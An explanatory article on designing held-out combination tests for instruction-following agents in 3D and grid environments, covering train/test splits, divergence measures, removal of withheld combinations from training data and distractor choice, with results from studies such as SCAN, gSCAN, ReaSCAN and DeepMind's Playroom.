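# Testing whether instruction-following agents in 3D environments can handle object combinations they were not trained on

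## What a held-out combination test measures

An embodied agent is a program that sees a three-dimensional environment through a camera view, moves around in it and handles objects. Many such agents are language-conditioned, meaning they are given their tasks in words. A held-out combination test checks whether an agent can follow an instruction that combines things it encountered only separately in training. For example, an agent that has encountered orange things and ducks, but never an orange duck, might be told to lift one. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. They test it mostly in simulated rooms, where they can control what the agent encounters during training.

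Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, used a small room with two everyday objects at random positions. Suppose the objects are a helicopter and a pencil, and the instruction is "lift a helicopter". At every time step the agent receives this text and an image from its own viewpoint, then picks one of 26 actions, such as moving forward, looking left, grabbing an object, or spinning the held object or pulling it closer. It gets no map or list of what the room contains. The agent receives a reward, which is a positive number, if it raises the helicopter above half a metre and keeps it there for two seconds. If it lifts the pencil, the episode ends without a reward.

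The pencil is a distractor, an object in the room that the instruction does not refer to. Without it, the agent could succeed by lifting whatever it found. That would be a shortcut, a way to get the right answer without understanding the combination. With the pencil there, the agent needs some grounding, a link between the word "helicopter" and the object in the scene.

An episode tests a held-out combination if the combination is absent from training but each of its elements occurs there. An element can be an object, a colour, a place or a verb. Hill and colleagues, for example, trained their agent to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. Finding meant coming within two metres of the object and keeping it in view for five time steps without lifting it. If the helicopter was among the objects the agent only had to find, "lift a helicopter" is a held-out combination, because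 the agent has learned about helicopters by finding them and about lifting from other objects. The split is the rule that assigns combinations to training or to test. The agent's parameters are fixed at test time, so it cannot learn the combination by practice.

One of the two ways agents learn their training combinations is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions and an algorithm adjusts its parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The algorithm tries to maximise the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ λᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and λ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reward alone can give the agent too little information to learn from. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) gave their agent a reward of 1 for the right object and −1 for the wrong one.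 It learned nothing in millions of episodes until they also made it predict things such as its next camera image and the words of the instruction.

The alternative is to train the agent to imitate demonstrations. People or a motion-planning program carry out the tasks, and training makes the agent more likely to pick the recorded action when given the recorded view and instruction. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) used imitation because human recordings were plentiful and there was no programmed rule for giving rewards.

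The meaning of "held out" depends slightly on whether the agent is trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. Under imitation, nobody has demonstrated the combination. Under reinforcement learning, the agent may well have picked up a helicopter by accident while learning to find one, but it has never been told to pick one up or rewarded for doing so.

### What is new in a test episode

Nearly every test episode is new in some way. The simulator that Hermann and colleagues used draws the objects, their colours and patterns, their positions and the floor plan from billions of possibilities, so an agent rarely sees the same room twice. An agent must cope with this kind of novelty, a new layout, to do anything else, but it could lift pencils in a thousand different rooms and still be unable to handle a helicopter.

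A new object tests recognition, such as whether the agent can tell that an unfamiliar shape is a helicopter. A new word is harder, because the agent can't work out what it refers to, however well it combines the words it knows. A new environment, such as another simulator or a real kitchen, may change the light, objects, camera and physics all at once. Success there is impressive, but if the agent fails, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

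The held-out combination test is designed to change only the pairing of object and movement. The agent has already encountered the object, the word, the movement and the type of room in training. If it does clearly worse on "lift a helicopter" than on comparable instructions from training, the most likely cause is that it never trained on that pairing.

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division in robotics, sorting changes to a task by whether they alter the image, the instruction or the behaviour that the task requires. Going from "pick carrot" to "pick knife" when both lie on the table changes the instruction and the behaviour but not the image. However, the taxonomy compares a test task with only one base task, whereas "pick knife" is a held-out combination only if no example in the whole training set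 contains it. That is much harder to establish for a policy with a very large training set.

A policy's success rate can vary widely with the kind of novelty it faces. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained seven policies by imitation in *MESA*, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, and tested each kind of novelty on its own set of tasks. The strongest policy, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that is built on a pretrained image-and-text model and turns camera images and an instruction into movements. With a single arm, it succeeded in 62.8% of trials on tasks from training, 55.4% with unfamiliar examples of familiar objects, 46.7% on new combinations of familiar subtasks and 26.4% with object categories missing from its benchmark training.

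These differences don't reflect novelty alone, because each set contains different tasks. π0.5 scored 68.6% with objects placed on the half of the table where they had never been in training, which is better than its overall score on the training tasks. The set for new combinations includes both unfamiliar object pairings and longer tasks, such as two pick-and-place tasks in a row, so part of the drop to 46.7% may come from length. Still, a single "generalisation score" would hide a spread of more than forty points in this policy's results.

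### Where the question comes from

The idea behind the test comes from an argument about human thought. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) observed that English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They used the term "systematicity" for this link between the ability to understand some sentences and the ability to understand certain others. By contrast, a traveller can memorise one line of a phrase book without knowing the next.

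Fodor and Pylyshyn used this to argue against neural networks as a theory of the mind. The two abilities always come together, which is expected if people build both sentences from the same parts but hard to explain if they store each sentence as an unbroken whole. They concluded that thoughts must have parts too, and that the neural networks of the day had only statistical associations to work with. They limited the claim to syntax. Someone can know the word "cat" and not know what "deciduous conifer" refers to without being unsystematic, which is a good reason not to count failures on new words as failures to combine.

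A held-out combination test lets researchers study systematicity by experiment, but it measures only behaviour, so it cannot settle the whole philosophical dispute. If an agent lifts every withheld object, it has acted as a systematic agent would on those objects, but the test does not show whether its network represents "lift" and "helicopter" as separate parts. Hill and colleagues prefer to ask how far a network generalises and under what conditions, and they point out that even people often reason unsystematically.

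*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) revived the question with a text-only experiment. Lake and Baroni created SCAN, a small artificial language with 20,910 commands, such as "jump around right" or "walk left twice", each of which translates into exactly one sequence of action symbols. They trained recurrent neural networks, which process a command word by word, to produce the translation. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest, the best network got 99.8% right. In another test, the training commands included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. The best network then translated 1.2% of the combinations with "jump" correctly.

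A random split tests the network on commands it has never seen, but nearly all their parts appeared in very similar arrangements during training, so a high score is weak evidence of systematicity. The networks did not fail every deliberate split, however. When training included "turn left" only as a command on its own, the best network still reached 90%, apparently because the turning action also occurred in other commands, such as "walk left". How an element appears elsewhere in training can therefore matter as much as whether it appears.

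### What a room adds to a sentence

In SCAN, the network receives the complete command, and there is one correct answer. An agent in a room sees only what is in front of its camera. The helicopter may be behind it, so the agent has to remember the instruction's target while it looks around. Many sequences of actions would also be equally correct.

The tasks are also long. Hill and colleagues report that a simple "find" instruction takes a trained agent about 20 decisions in the 3D room, compared with six in a flat grid version of the task, and that lifting an object or putting it somewhere takes around 50. The agent can also fail because of the physics. To put something on a bed, it must carry the object over the bed without catching the bed-head, then let it drop gently. An agent can therefore understand a new combination and still fail to carry out the instruction, which cannot happen in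 the same way to a program that outputs symbols.

A simulator's physics can also make a test easier than it looks. In Hill and colleagues' simulator, lifting works in much the same way whatever the object's shape. Their agent lifted the withheld objects almost without error, but it could reuse a movement it had already learned. A real gripper has to grasp a helicopter and a pencil quite differently, so a new combination of words may also require a new movement. The test then no longer measures only whether the agent can handle the new combination.

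### Held-out and rare combinations

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly which combinations are held out. An instruction is a list of elements, l = (l₁, …, lₙ), and p(l) is its probability in the training data. Training combinations have p(l) > 0, and held-out combinations are valid combinations with p(l) = 0. For the test to be about combination, each element must also occur in the training data, so p(lᵢ) > 0 for every i. A rare combination has a nonzero p(l) that is small compared with the frequency of its elements.

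Including a few combinations in training can have a very different effect from including none, so a split that lets a few examples through by mistake can turn a failure into a respectable score. When Lake and Baroni added just 8 different combinations with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the others rose from about 1% to 38%. It was 78% with 16 combinations and 88% with 32.

Results for robot policies are less encouraging about what a few examples can do. In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a policy trained on ten tasks with roughly equal numbers of demonstrations to one trained on a lopsided version of the same data. For "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", cutting the demonstrations from 47 to 8 lowered success from 52.2% to zero, although bowls and the cabinet top also occurred in other tasks. In 93% of the trials, the arm did not get close to the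 bowl. The drop can't all be attributed to the rarity of the combination, because the lopsided set was also only about a third of the size and had few demonstrations of other objects being placed on top of the cabinet.

In *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what a policy does when one object is rare in its training data. They placed two objects to the left and right of a container and gave one of them up to 20 times as many demonstrations as the other. As the imbalance grew, the arm more often started towards the frequent object when the instruction named the rare one. When the researchers swapped which object was frequent, the preference switched sides too. Because the design reduces the number of rare demonstrations as it increases the imbalance, it cannot separate the effects of the two. But the results show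 that a policy can fail on a rare combination because it follows a learned preference instead of the instruction, so a tester interested in unseen combinations should report them separately from rare ones.

### Why no training set is large enough

A modest household vocabulary of 50 objects, 10 colours, 10 verbs and 20 places has 90 elements, which make 50 × 10 × 10 × 20 = 100,000 combinations. Fifty well-chosen training tasks would show the agent every element at least once and leave 99,950 combinations unseen. Some of these make no sense, but removing even nine in ten would leave thousands. *MESA* provides 100 demonstrations for each of its single-arm training tasks. At that rate, demonstrating all 100,000 combinations would take ten million demonstrations.

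The number of combinations grows just as quickly in real tests. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) combine six verbs, six colours, six objects, six sizes and five positions on a table into 6,480 instructions. For N factors that can each take k values, *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) estimates that covering every combination takes on the order of kᴺ changes to the scene, compared with about k × N to cover every value.

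Nobody can test all the combinations either, so failures can go unnoticed. An agent that handles 99% of the 100,000 combinations still fails on 1,000 of them, and a test of 100 random combinations would miss all of those failures more than a third of the time. The failures may also be in places where a person would not look. One of Lake and Baroni's more successful networks correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. All 45 of its errors were on commands that used "and" or "after" to join "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another phrase. Yet it translated both phrases correctly on their own and got many other joined commands right, including "turn left thrice and turn left".

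Agents can sometimes handle new combinations, which matters because training on every combination would be impractical. Wang and colleagues had a simulated arm put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. When it was trained on 4 tasks, enough for every object, container and button to occur once, the arm succeeded in under 1% of trials on the tasks it had not seen. With 8 training tasks, it succeeded in 24%. They then chose 16 training tasks so that every pair of elements occurred exactly once, and success on the other 48 rose to 78.2%, almost the same as the 78.6% that a policy trained on all 64 tasks achieved across the full set. The policy received its instructions as codes for the object, container and button, so it did not have to interpret sentences. Covering every pair in the household vocabulary would take at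 least 1,000 combinations, or 1% of the total, because each of the 50 objects must be paired with each of the 20 places. It is unknown whether covering pairs would be enough there, and Wang and colleagues expect that longer tasks may need larger groups of elements to occur together in training.

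## Choosing the combinations and removing them from training

Wang and colleagues made sure that every pair of elements appeared together in training. To hold out a pair instead, a designer has to choose which elements to keep apart and then find every place in the training data where they occur together.

### Which pair to break

Most instructions to an agent in a room contain several elements, and a designer can keep almost any two of them from appearing together in training. The table gives an example of each common kind of pair.

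| Pair | Withheld instruction | What training still contains |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | "find a red ball" | other red objects, and balls in other colours |
| Verb and object | "lift a helicopter" | finding helicopters, and lifting other objects |
| Object and place | "lift the mug by the window" | mugs elsewhere, and other objects by the window |
| Object and receptacle | "put the pencil on the bed" | putting pencils on the tray, and other objects on the bed |
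| Operator and object | "find something that is not a box" | finding boxes, and "not" with other objects |
| Two objects | "put the robot near the teddy" | the robot near other things, and other things near the teddy |

Colour and shape make the simplest pair. Both are visible in a single camera image, and the agent moves in the same way whatever the colour. A verb and an object are harder to combine if the movement depends on the object. An instruction that names a place may require the agent to search the room, and the description of the place can itself be a combination. In *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Suri and colleagues (2023) put signs with directions such as "the second office in the third row" in simulated office buildings, and tested agents on phrases that had not occurred in training.

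Negation is unusual because the word "not" doesn't refer to anything the agent can see. When Hill and colleagues told their agent to find something that was not a box, the room contained a box and one other object, and the agent had to go to the other one. During training, the agent had practised finding every object in the set, but had met "not" with only some of their names.

With two objects, the order can also matter. "Put red on green" and "put green on red" contain the same words, so a designer can train an agent on one and test it on the other, in a physical version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John and the girl.

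In a three-element instruction such as "put a pencil on the bed", it is easy to mistake which combination is new. Hill and colleagues trained their agent to lift every object, but to put only some of them on the bed or the tray. If the pencil was one of the withheld objects, the agent had never put it anywhere, so the verb and the object were a new pair regardless of the bed. A designer who wants the pencil and the bed to be the only new pair has to include "put a pencil on the tray" in training. Also adding "lift the pencil on the bed" would make every pair familiar and leave only the three-way combination new, which is the kind of test Wang and colleagues ran.

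The designer must also decide whether the agent may practise the held-out action in training under a different description. In one version of the lifting test, Hill and colleagues let their agent lift every object in training, including pencils, but the lifting instructions named objects only by colour, as in "lift a green object". The agent learned the word "pencil" from instructions to find one, so "lift a pencil" was a new combination of words for something it had already done. In the other version, it had never had to lift a pencil under any description. The agent did about equally well in both versions, but the distinction could matter a great deal for a real gripper.

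### The corner split

A designer can divide the colours into two sets, c and c′, and the shapes into two sets, s and s′. The agent trains on every pairing of these sets except c′ with s′, which is used only for the test. If red is in c′ and ball is in s′, the agent can learn "red" from red objects of other shapes and "ball" from balls of other colours, but it never trains on a red ball. Hill and colleagues used this design to compare a 3D room with a flat grid world.

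With 10 colours and 10 shapes, there are 100 pairs. If c′ and s′ have three members each, the test block contains 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. The other 91 go to training: 7 × 7 = 49 from c with s, 7 × 3 = 21 from c with s′, and 3 × 7 = 21 from c′ with s. In training, each colour in c′ still occurs with seven shapes, and each shape in s′ occurs with seven colours. A larger test block makes the test harder. If c′ and s′ have seven members each, the test block contains 49 pairs, and each colour in c′ occurs with only three shapes in training.

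The designer can instead withhold single pairs at random. If nine pairs are withheld, a colour in a test pair will on average have appeared in training with about eight of the other nine shapes, compared with seven in the corner split. The gap widens as more pairs are withheld. With 49 pairs, the average is between four and five shapes, compared with three in the corner split, and the designer has to check that every colour and shape still appears in training.

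With random pairs, any colour or shape can appear in the test, so the result depends less on which ones happened to be in c′ and s′. But training may still include pairs that are very similar to the test pairs. DeepMind's Playroom, the simulated room in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), has both pink and magenta toys. An agent trained on pink ducks might pass a test on magenta ducks by treating the two colours as one. In a corner split, the designer can put both colours in c′, so that the agent sees neither on a duck during training.

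Withholding a whole colour from training tests the agent on a new word rather than a new combination of known words. In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023), an agent trained without any episodes that contained certain object names and colour words, then had to lift one of five objects. The agent could already lift things but did not know the words, and it did about as well as guessing, succeeding in 19.6% of trials when the instruction gave the object's name and 18.4% when it gave the colour. After retraining with correct labels, it reached 97.6% and 99.5%.

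Sometimes an agent can work out an unfamiliar element by elimination. *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave just one object in each environment an unknown colour or type, so that the agent could identify it by ruling out the objects it knew. An agent that can do this could still fail to combine familiar elements.

### Element and combination divergence

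A corner split is easy to draw for two elements, but designers need a more general rule for longer instructions or existing data. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed one for text in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. Under their rule, each element (an "atom") should be about as frequent in the test as in training, while the frequencies of combinations ("compounds") should differ as much as possible.

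In their example, the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Each film, verb and question form appears equally often in both sets, but the verbs are swapped.

To measure how far a split meets these aims, Keysers and colleagues compare the two sets of frequencies with a formula called the Chernoff coefficient:

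C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of the training data that item k makes up, and qₖ is its share of the test data. The coefficient is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if training and test have no items in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives the divergence. For elements they set α to 0.5, and for combinations to 0.1:

Element divergence: D_A = 1 − C₀.₅

Combination divergence: D_C = 1 − C₀.₁

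D_A uses an α of 0.5, which gives training and test frequencies equal weight, so any mismatch in how often an element occurs raises D_A. D_C depends mostly on whether a combination occurs in training at all, because its α is 0.1 and pₖ^α therefore stays fairly large even when pₖ is tiny. Keysers and colleagues keep D_A at or below 0.02 and make D_C as large as they can.

Suppose half of the training episodes are about red balls and half about blue mugs, and the test episodes are split equally between red mugs and blue balls. Red, blue, ball and mug each make up a quarter of the elements in both sets, so D_A = 1 − 4 × √(¼ × ¼) = 0. The two sets share no combinations, so D_C = 1.

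By these measures the split is ideal, but it is also unfair. Every red thing in training was a ball and every ball was red, so the agent could not tell which word referred to the colour. If it took "red" to mean round and "mug" to mean blue, it would succeed throughout training and then go to a blue ball when told to find a "red mug". The divergences do not detect this problem, so the designer also has to make sure that each element occurs with enough different partners for its meaning to be clear.

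The corner split has a different weakness. In the 10-by-10 example, its combination divergence is 1, but the test contains only colours from c′ and shapes from s′. Those colours appear in just 21 of the 91 training pairs, and so do those shapes. If the agent trains on all 91 pairs equally often, the coefficient for elements is √(21/91) ≈ 0.48, so D_A is 0.52, far above the limit of 0.02. A low score might therefore partly reflect less practice with those colours and shapes.

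A designer can avoid this by withholding ten pairs, one in each row and column of the grid. Each colour and shape then has the same relative frequency in training as in the test, so D_A is 0 and D_C is 1. The test is easier than the corner split because each colour still occurs with nine shapes in training, but withholding three pairs from every row and column would reduce this to seven.

Keysers and colleagues applied their method to a large set of questions generated by a program from 443 rules, which served as the elements. To make a split, an algorithm adds questions to the training and test sets one at a time, choosing each to keep the two divergences near their targets. Keysers and colleagues then trained a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate the questions into database queries. It got 98.5% right after a random split and 17.9% after splits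 with a combination divergence of about 0.7. Even with divergence this high, not every test combination is necessarily new, because some can occur in both sets if their frequencies differ enough.

*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020), which also deals with text, relaxes the method by requiring only that each element appear at least once in training. This rule is easier to satisfy with natural data, but a network may fail on a word that appears only once because it has had too little training on that word. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) extends the original measure to kitchen videos labelled with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes. The resulting split has an element divergence below 0.02 and a combination divergence above 0.6. This shows that the method can handle actions and objects, although no agent has to carry out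 the actions.

A higher divergence does not always make a test harder. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) added made-up words and structures to the training commands in a version of SCAN, keeping the test commands fixed and the amount of training data roughly constant. Both divergences rose because the test used none of the additions, but test accuracy also rose, from around 0–3% to between 60% and 90%. Moisio et al. call combination divergence "too vague" for general use.

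The two results are compatible. Keysers and colleagues raised the divergence mostly by making the test combinations less like those in training, while Moisio and colleagues raised it by giving the network more varied examples to learn from. D_C can therefore help a designer choose between splits of the same data, but it predicts difficulty poorly when the training sets have different vocabularies.

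### Rarity as a dose

A designer can also vary how often a combination occurs in training. For example, one agent would train on no episodes about orange ducks, and three otherwise identical agents would train on 1, 10 and 100 such episodes. The designer would then plot the agents' success with orange ducks against the number of these episodes in their training.

Adding an episode about an orange duck also gives the agent more practice with orange things and with ducks. To avoid this, each time the designer adds an episode about an orange duck, they also add one about a red mug and remove one about an orange mug and one about a red duck. This keeps the total number of episodes and the counts for orange, red, duck and mug the same. The designer also has to say what counts as one occurrence of a combination, because an agent that learns by imitation may train on the same recording many times.

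The results would also show how thoroughly a combination has to be removed when it is meant to be absent from training. A single missed episode could ruin the test if success jumps from 30% to 80% with the first occurrence, but a few missed episodes hardly matter if success barely changes between 0 and 10 occurrences.

The divergence formula gives a very large weight to a combination's first occurrence in training. If a test consists of one combination that makes up n of N training episodes, its combination divergence is 1 − (n/N)^0.1. With 10,000 episodes, this falls from 1 at zero occurrences to 0.60 at one, 0.50 at ten and 0.37 at a hundred, so the first occurrence lowers the divergence by more than the next 99 together. This weighting follows from the choice of α and is not a finding about how agents learn. Lake and Baroni's networks did improve quickly when training included a few combinations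 with "jump", but the experimenters added different commands, not repeats of one.

A non-exhaustive literature search found no embodied study that varies the number of training examples of a single combination in this way. The closest experiment it found, in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, varies the amount of training data for a group of verbs. The DeepMind team removed 73,000 episodes whose instructions contained "put", "place" or "position", then returned an eighth, a quarter, a half or all of them. With an eighth of these episodes, about 9,000, and all the other data, the agent reached 60% of the performance it had with the full set. When trained on that eighth alone, it reached 7%. Training on other tasks clearly made the small number of episodes more effective. But the experiment used thousands of episodes with many different objects, so it is weak evidence for the effect of one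 or ten examples of a particular combination.

Other studies vary how many combinations the agent trains on. In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024), a robot learned commands made from five nouns and eight verbs, such as "move green left". It trained on 80%, 60% or 40% of the 40 possible pairs. This shows the effect of leaving out more pairs, but not what happens when one pair appears less often in training.

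Every training set in *Generalization in Multimodal Language Learning from Simulation* (2021) has 5,000 interactions, and its combinations occur about equally often. Adding objects or colours therefore gives the agent more variety but fewer examples of each combination, and either could affect its success.

### Removing every occurrence

If a program wrote the instructions from templates, orange ducks can be removed from recorded episodes by searching the instructions for "orange duck" and deleting the matches. When people wrote the instructions, this search can miss episodes because wording and spelling vary. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, one person typed an instruction in their own words and another carried it out in the Playroom. The team needed a long table of corrections for the typing, which changes "duk", "duxk" and "bird" to "duck", and "ornge" and "oramge" to "orange".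 A search of the uncorrected text would miss all of these variants.

People also refer to objects without naming them. One participant wrote "please lift the object next to the magenta table", apparently meaning a red toy aeroplane. The other participant lifted a blue keyboard near the same table instead. A search for "keyboard" would miss this episode, even though it shows someone lifting one.

A more serious problem is that a room contains objects nobody mentions. The Playroom has between 4 and 12 small objects at a time, so the agent may see an orange duck on the floor while two people deal with a teddy. This mattered particularly for this agent because an extra training exercise required it to decide, at each step, whether an object of a given colour, such as a "yellow duck", was in view. An orange duck in the background could therefore have taught the agent what "orange duck" meant,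 even if no instruction ever included those words.

In a simulator, the game engine records each object's type and colour, so the designer can use a program to find every episode with an orange duck in the room.

This filter checks only the objects in the room, so it would also keep episodes where someone mentions an orange duck that isn't there. In about 14,000 of the Playroom episodes, the participant's task was to ask whether something existed, and one could reasonably ask "Is there an orange duck in the room?" when there wasn't one. The agent would learn nothing about what an orange duck looks like from such an episode, but it could still encounter the words together. If the words themselves must be a new combination, the designer has to search the text as well.

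If the agent also practises in newly generated rooms, the withheld combinations have to be kept out of those rooms as well as the recordings. *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (2021) reserves 15 instructions with new pairs of attributes and objects for the test. The program that fills the training rooms draws its objects from the 55 training instructions, so the withheld pairs appear in neither the rooms nor the instructions used for training.

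*FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) modifies a grid world whose original program placed objects first and then generated an instruction to fit them. The modified program chooses the instruction first and builds the scene around it, so the designer can control which colours and shapes the agent has to find. The program still has to keep withheld combinations from appearing among the distractors.

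If a policy is built on a model pretrained on web images and text, none of these methods can show that a combination is new to it, because the pretraining data may include that combination.

### The orange duck experiment

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the DeepMind team picked a colour and an object at random, orange and duck, and used the game engine to find every recorded episode with an orange duck in the room. They found about 23,000 among 610,608 episodes, or 3.8%. This is close to the roughly 3.4% expected by chance if the program draws evenly from the Playroom's 23 kinds of small object and 10 colours. So the instruction in most of these episodes was probably about something else, and a search of the text would have left them in the training data.

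The team removed all these episodes and kept orange ducks out of the rooms where the agent practised. They left in other orange objects and ducks of other colours. For comparison, they trained the same kind of agent on an equal number of episodes with no restriction on the objects.

In the Lift test, the agent had to "lift an orange duck" in a room that contained at least one orange duck and ducks of other colours. In the Colour test, the room contained a single orange duck, and the agent had to answer "What colour is the duck?" The agent that had never encountered an orange duck did almost as well on both tests as the comparison agent. Both may still have been far from perfect, since a larger agent trained by the same method succeeded in only 76% of ordinary Lift tasks and 47% of ordinary Colour tasks, while people succeeded in 93% and 73%.

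The Colour test is good evidence that the agent could combine a colour and a shape it had not seen together. It had to recognise orange on a shape it had seen only in other colours, and give an answer that had never been correct for a duck. The team do not say whether they also removed "orange duck" from the exercise in which the agent judged what was in view. If they left it in, the correct answer was always that none was in view, which would hardly have helped the agent in the test.

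The Lift test is harder to interpret. The agent could not reliably succeed by following the word "duck" alone, because there were also ducks in other colours. But it might have succeeded by following "orange" alone, depending on what else was in the room. The team say that they provided appropriate distractors, but the only ones they describe are the other ducks. If the program chose the remaining objects in the usual way, each had a one in ten chance of being orange, and about half the rooms would have had no other orange object that the agent could lift. In those rooms, the agent could have succeeded without using the word "duck".

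## Building test rooms that only the combination can solve

An agent that follows only the word "orange" can sometimes pass a test about orange ducks, so a designer has to choose the distractors as carefully as the withheld combinations.

### What one word is worth

Suppose an agent that understands only colour words is told to "find a red ball" in a room containing a red ball and one distractor. It will go to the ball if the distractor is another colour, but if the distractor is also red, it will pick one of the two at random.

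Suppose the target is a red ball and the agent uses only the word "red". With 10 colours and 10 shapes, the distractor can be any of 99 other pairs, and 9 of those are red. If a program draws the distractor at random, the agent has to guess in 9/99 = 1/11 of the rooms, and half of its guesses are right. It scores 1 − ½ × 1/11, or about 95%. Most readers would mistake that for strong evidence of compositional generalisation.

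Suppose the target is a red ball and each room has one distractor. If every distractor is a red object of another shape, an agent that understands only colour words scores 50%, the same as an agent that ignores the instruction. But an agent that understands only shape words scores 100%, because the red ball is always the only ball. If half the distractors are red objects of other shapes and half are balls of other colours, the colour-only and shape-only agents both have to guess in half the rooms and score 75%.

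Adding objects lowers these scores further. If the target is the red ball in a room that also has a red mug, a blue ball and a blue mug, an agent that uses only colour or only shape has two candidates and scores 50%, while choosing at random scores 25%. The blue mug is needed even though it shares neither colour nor shape with the target. Without it, the red ball would be the only object that shares its colour with one object and its shape with another, and an agent trained in rooms built this way could learn to find the target without any instruction.

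A test designer can easily build a room that accidentally makes one word of the instruction unnecessary. Hermann and colleagues illustrate their environment with the instruction "pick the pink striped ladder" and three distractors: a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush. No other object is both striped and a ladder, so an agent could ignore "pink" and always be right. Replacing the hairbrush with a blue striped ladder would have prevented this.

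### What happened in grid worlds

The best-documented case of weak distractors comes from a 2D grid world. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, which places SCAN-like commands such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously" on a six-by-six grid. The network receives a symbolic description of every cell and must produce the whole action sequence correctly. One test held out the phrase "yellow square". Yellow squares had been targets in training, but the commands had referred to them only as "square", "small square" or "big square".

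Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) found in *ReaSCAN* that only 62.7% of these test examples required both words. The colour alone was enough in 25.2%, the shape alone in 10.6%, and either one in 1.4%.

These shares are almost what random selection would produce. gSCAN has four colours and three shapes, so a yellow square has 11 possible alternatives, and the program puts about half of them on the grid. If it picks five, it has a 6/11 × 5/10 = 27% chance of leaving out both other yellow shapes and a 6/11 × 5/10 × 4/9 = 12% chance of leaving out all three other squares. An agent that followed only "yellow" would find the right object about 61% of the time, compared with 17% for blind choice. The network that Ruis and colleagues trained averaged 55% on this test. That average is hard to interpret, because the results of the three training runs had a standard deviation of 39 points and some commands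 also included a size.

In another test by Ruis and colleagues, the network probably did ignore a word. They never used "small" for circles of one particular size during training, then tested the network on commands where the small circle was that size. If the command also named a colour, the grid always held two circles of that colour in different sizes, so an agent that ignored "small" would be right half the time. The network scored 53% on these commands, and they concluded that it was choosing between the two circles at random.

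Distractors can also make a test too hard. In a third test, red squares had never been targets in training but had often appeared as distractors. When told to go to the "red square", the network scored 8.5%, about half the score expected from choosing at random. It may have learned that a red square is never the target. To rule this out, the designer has to keep withheld combinations out of the training rooms altogether, as the DeepMind team did with orange ducks.

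In ReaSCAN, the successor to gSCAN, Wu and colleagues chose most of the distractors so that a particular misunderstanding would lead to a particular wrong object. Suppose the target is in the same column as a blue cylinder and the same row as a small red circle. One distractor is in the correct column but the wrong row. Another is in the same column as a red cylinder and the same row as a small blue circle, so an agent that mixed up the colours would choose it. The second kind matters because word order makes no difference in gSCAN, so a network could shuffle the words in "walk to the red square cautiously" and still follow the command.

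On commands with two such conditions, a network like the one in the gSCAN study scored 89.8% when all the distractors were random and 52.8% when Wu and colleagues chose them. A stronger network, which represents the objects and their relations as a graph, scored 98.0% with random distractors and 96.9% with chosen ones. With random distractors alone, the two networks would have looked fairly similar. Wu and colleagues trained a separate copy of each network for each kind of room, so the difference in scores between room types also reflects how hard the rooms are to learn from. These commands did not contain held-out combinations.

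They also repeated the "yellow square" test, this time with other yellow things and other squares in every grid. The graph network scored 92.3%, compared with 99.0% on ordinary commands, so it could combine the two words in most cases. The weaker network scored 50.4%, compared with 79.0%. In the same year, *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021) reported that general-purpose networks could largely solve the original gSCAN, and proposed a harder task in which the agent must reason about spatial relations between objects.

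### Success by elimination

An agent that has memorised each training phrase as a unit may still pass the test, even in a room with well-matched distractors. Suppose it has learned which object "red mug" refers to, but not that "red" means anything by itself. It is told to find a red ball in a room that contains a red ball and a red mug. The phrase "red ball" is new to it, but it recognises the other object as a "red mug", so it picks the ball. As long as the distractor is a familiar combination, choosing the unfamiliar object is always right, so the agent scores 100% without being able to combine words.

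Elimination may have helped the agent in the Lift test in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. The agent had encountered ducks of other colours many times, so the orange duck may have been the only unfamiliar object in the room. Elimination is less of a concern in the Colour test because the agent could not succeed by picking an object.

Three years earlier, Hermann and colleagues had prevented agents from finding the target by elimination. They never used a withheld colour-shape pair as the distractor in training. In the test rooms, they drew both the target and the distractor from the withheld pairs, so both were unfamiliar.

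The agents trained under two conditions. In the composition condition, the instructions were either single words, such as "ladder" or "red", or colour-shape pairs that were not withheld. In the decomposition condition, the agents received only the pairs, so they had to work out what each word meant from phrases such as "blue ladder" before they could combine the words in a new way.

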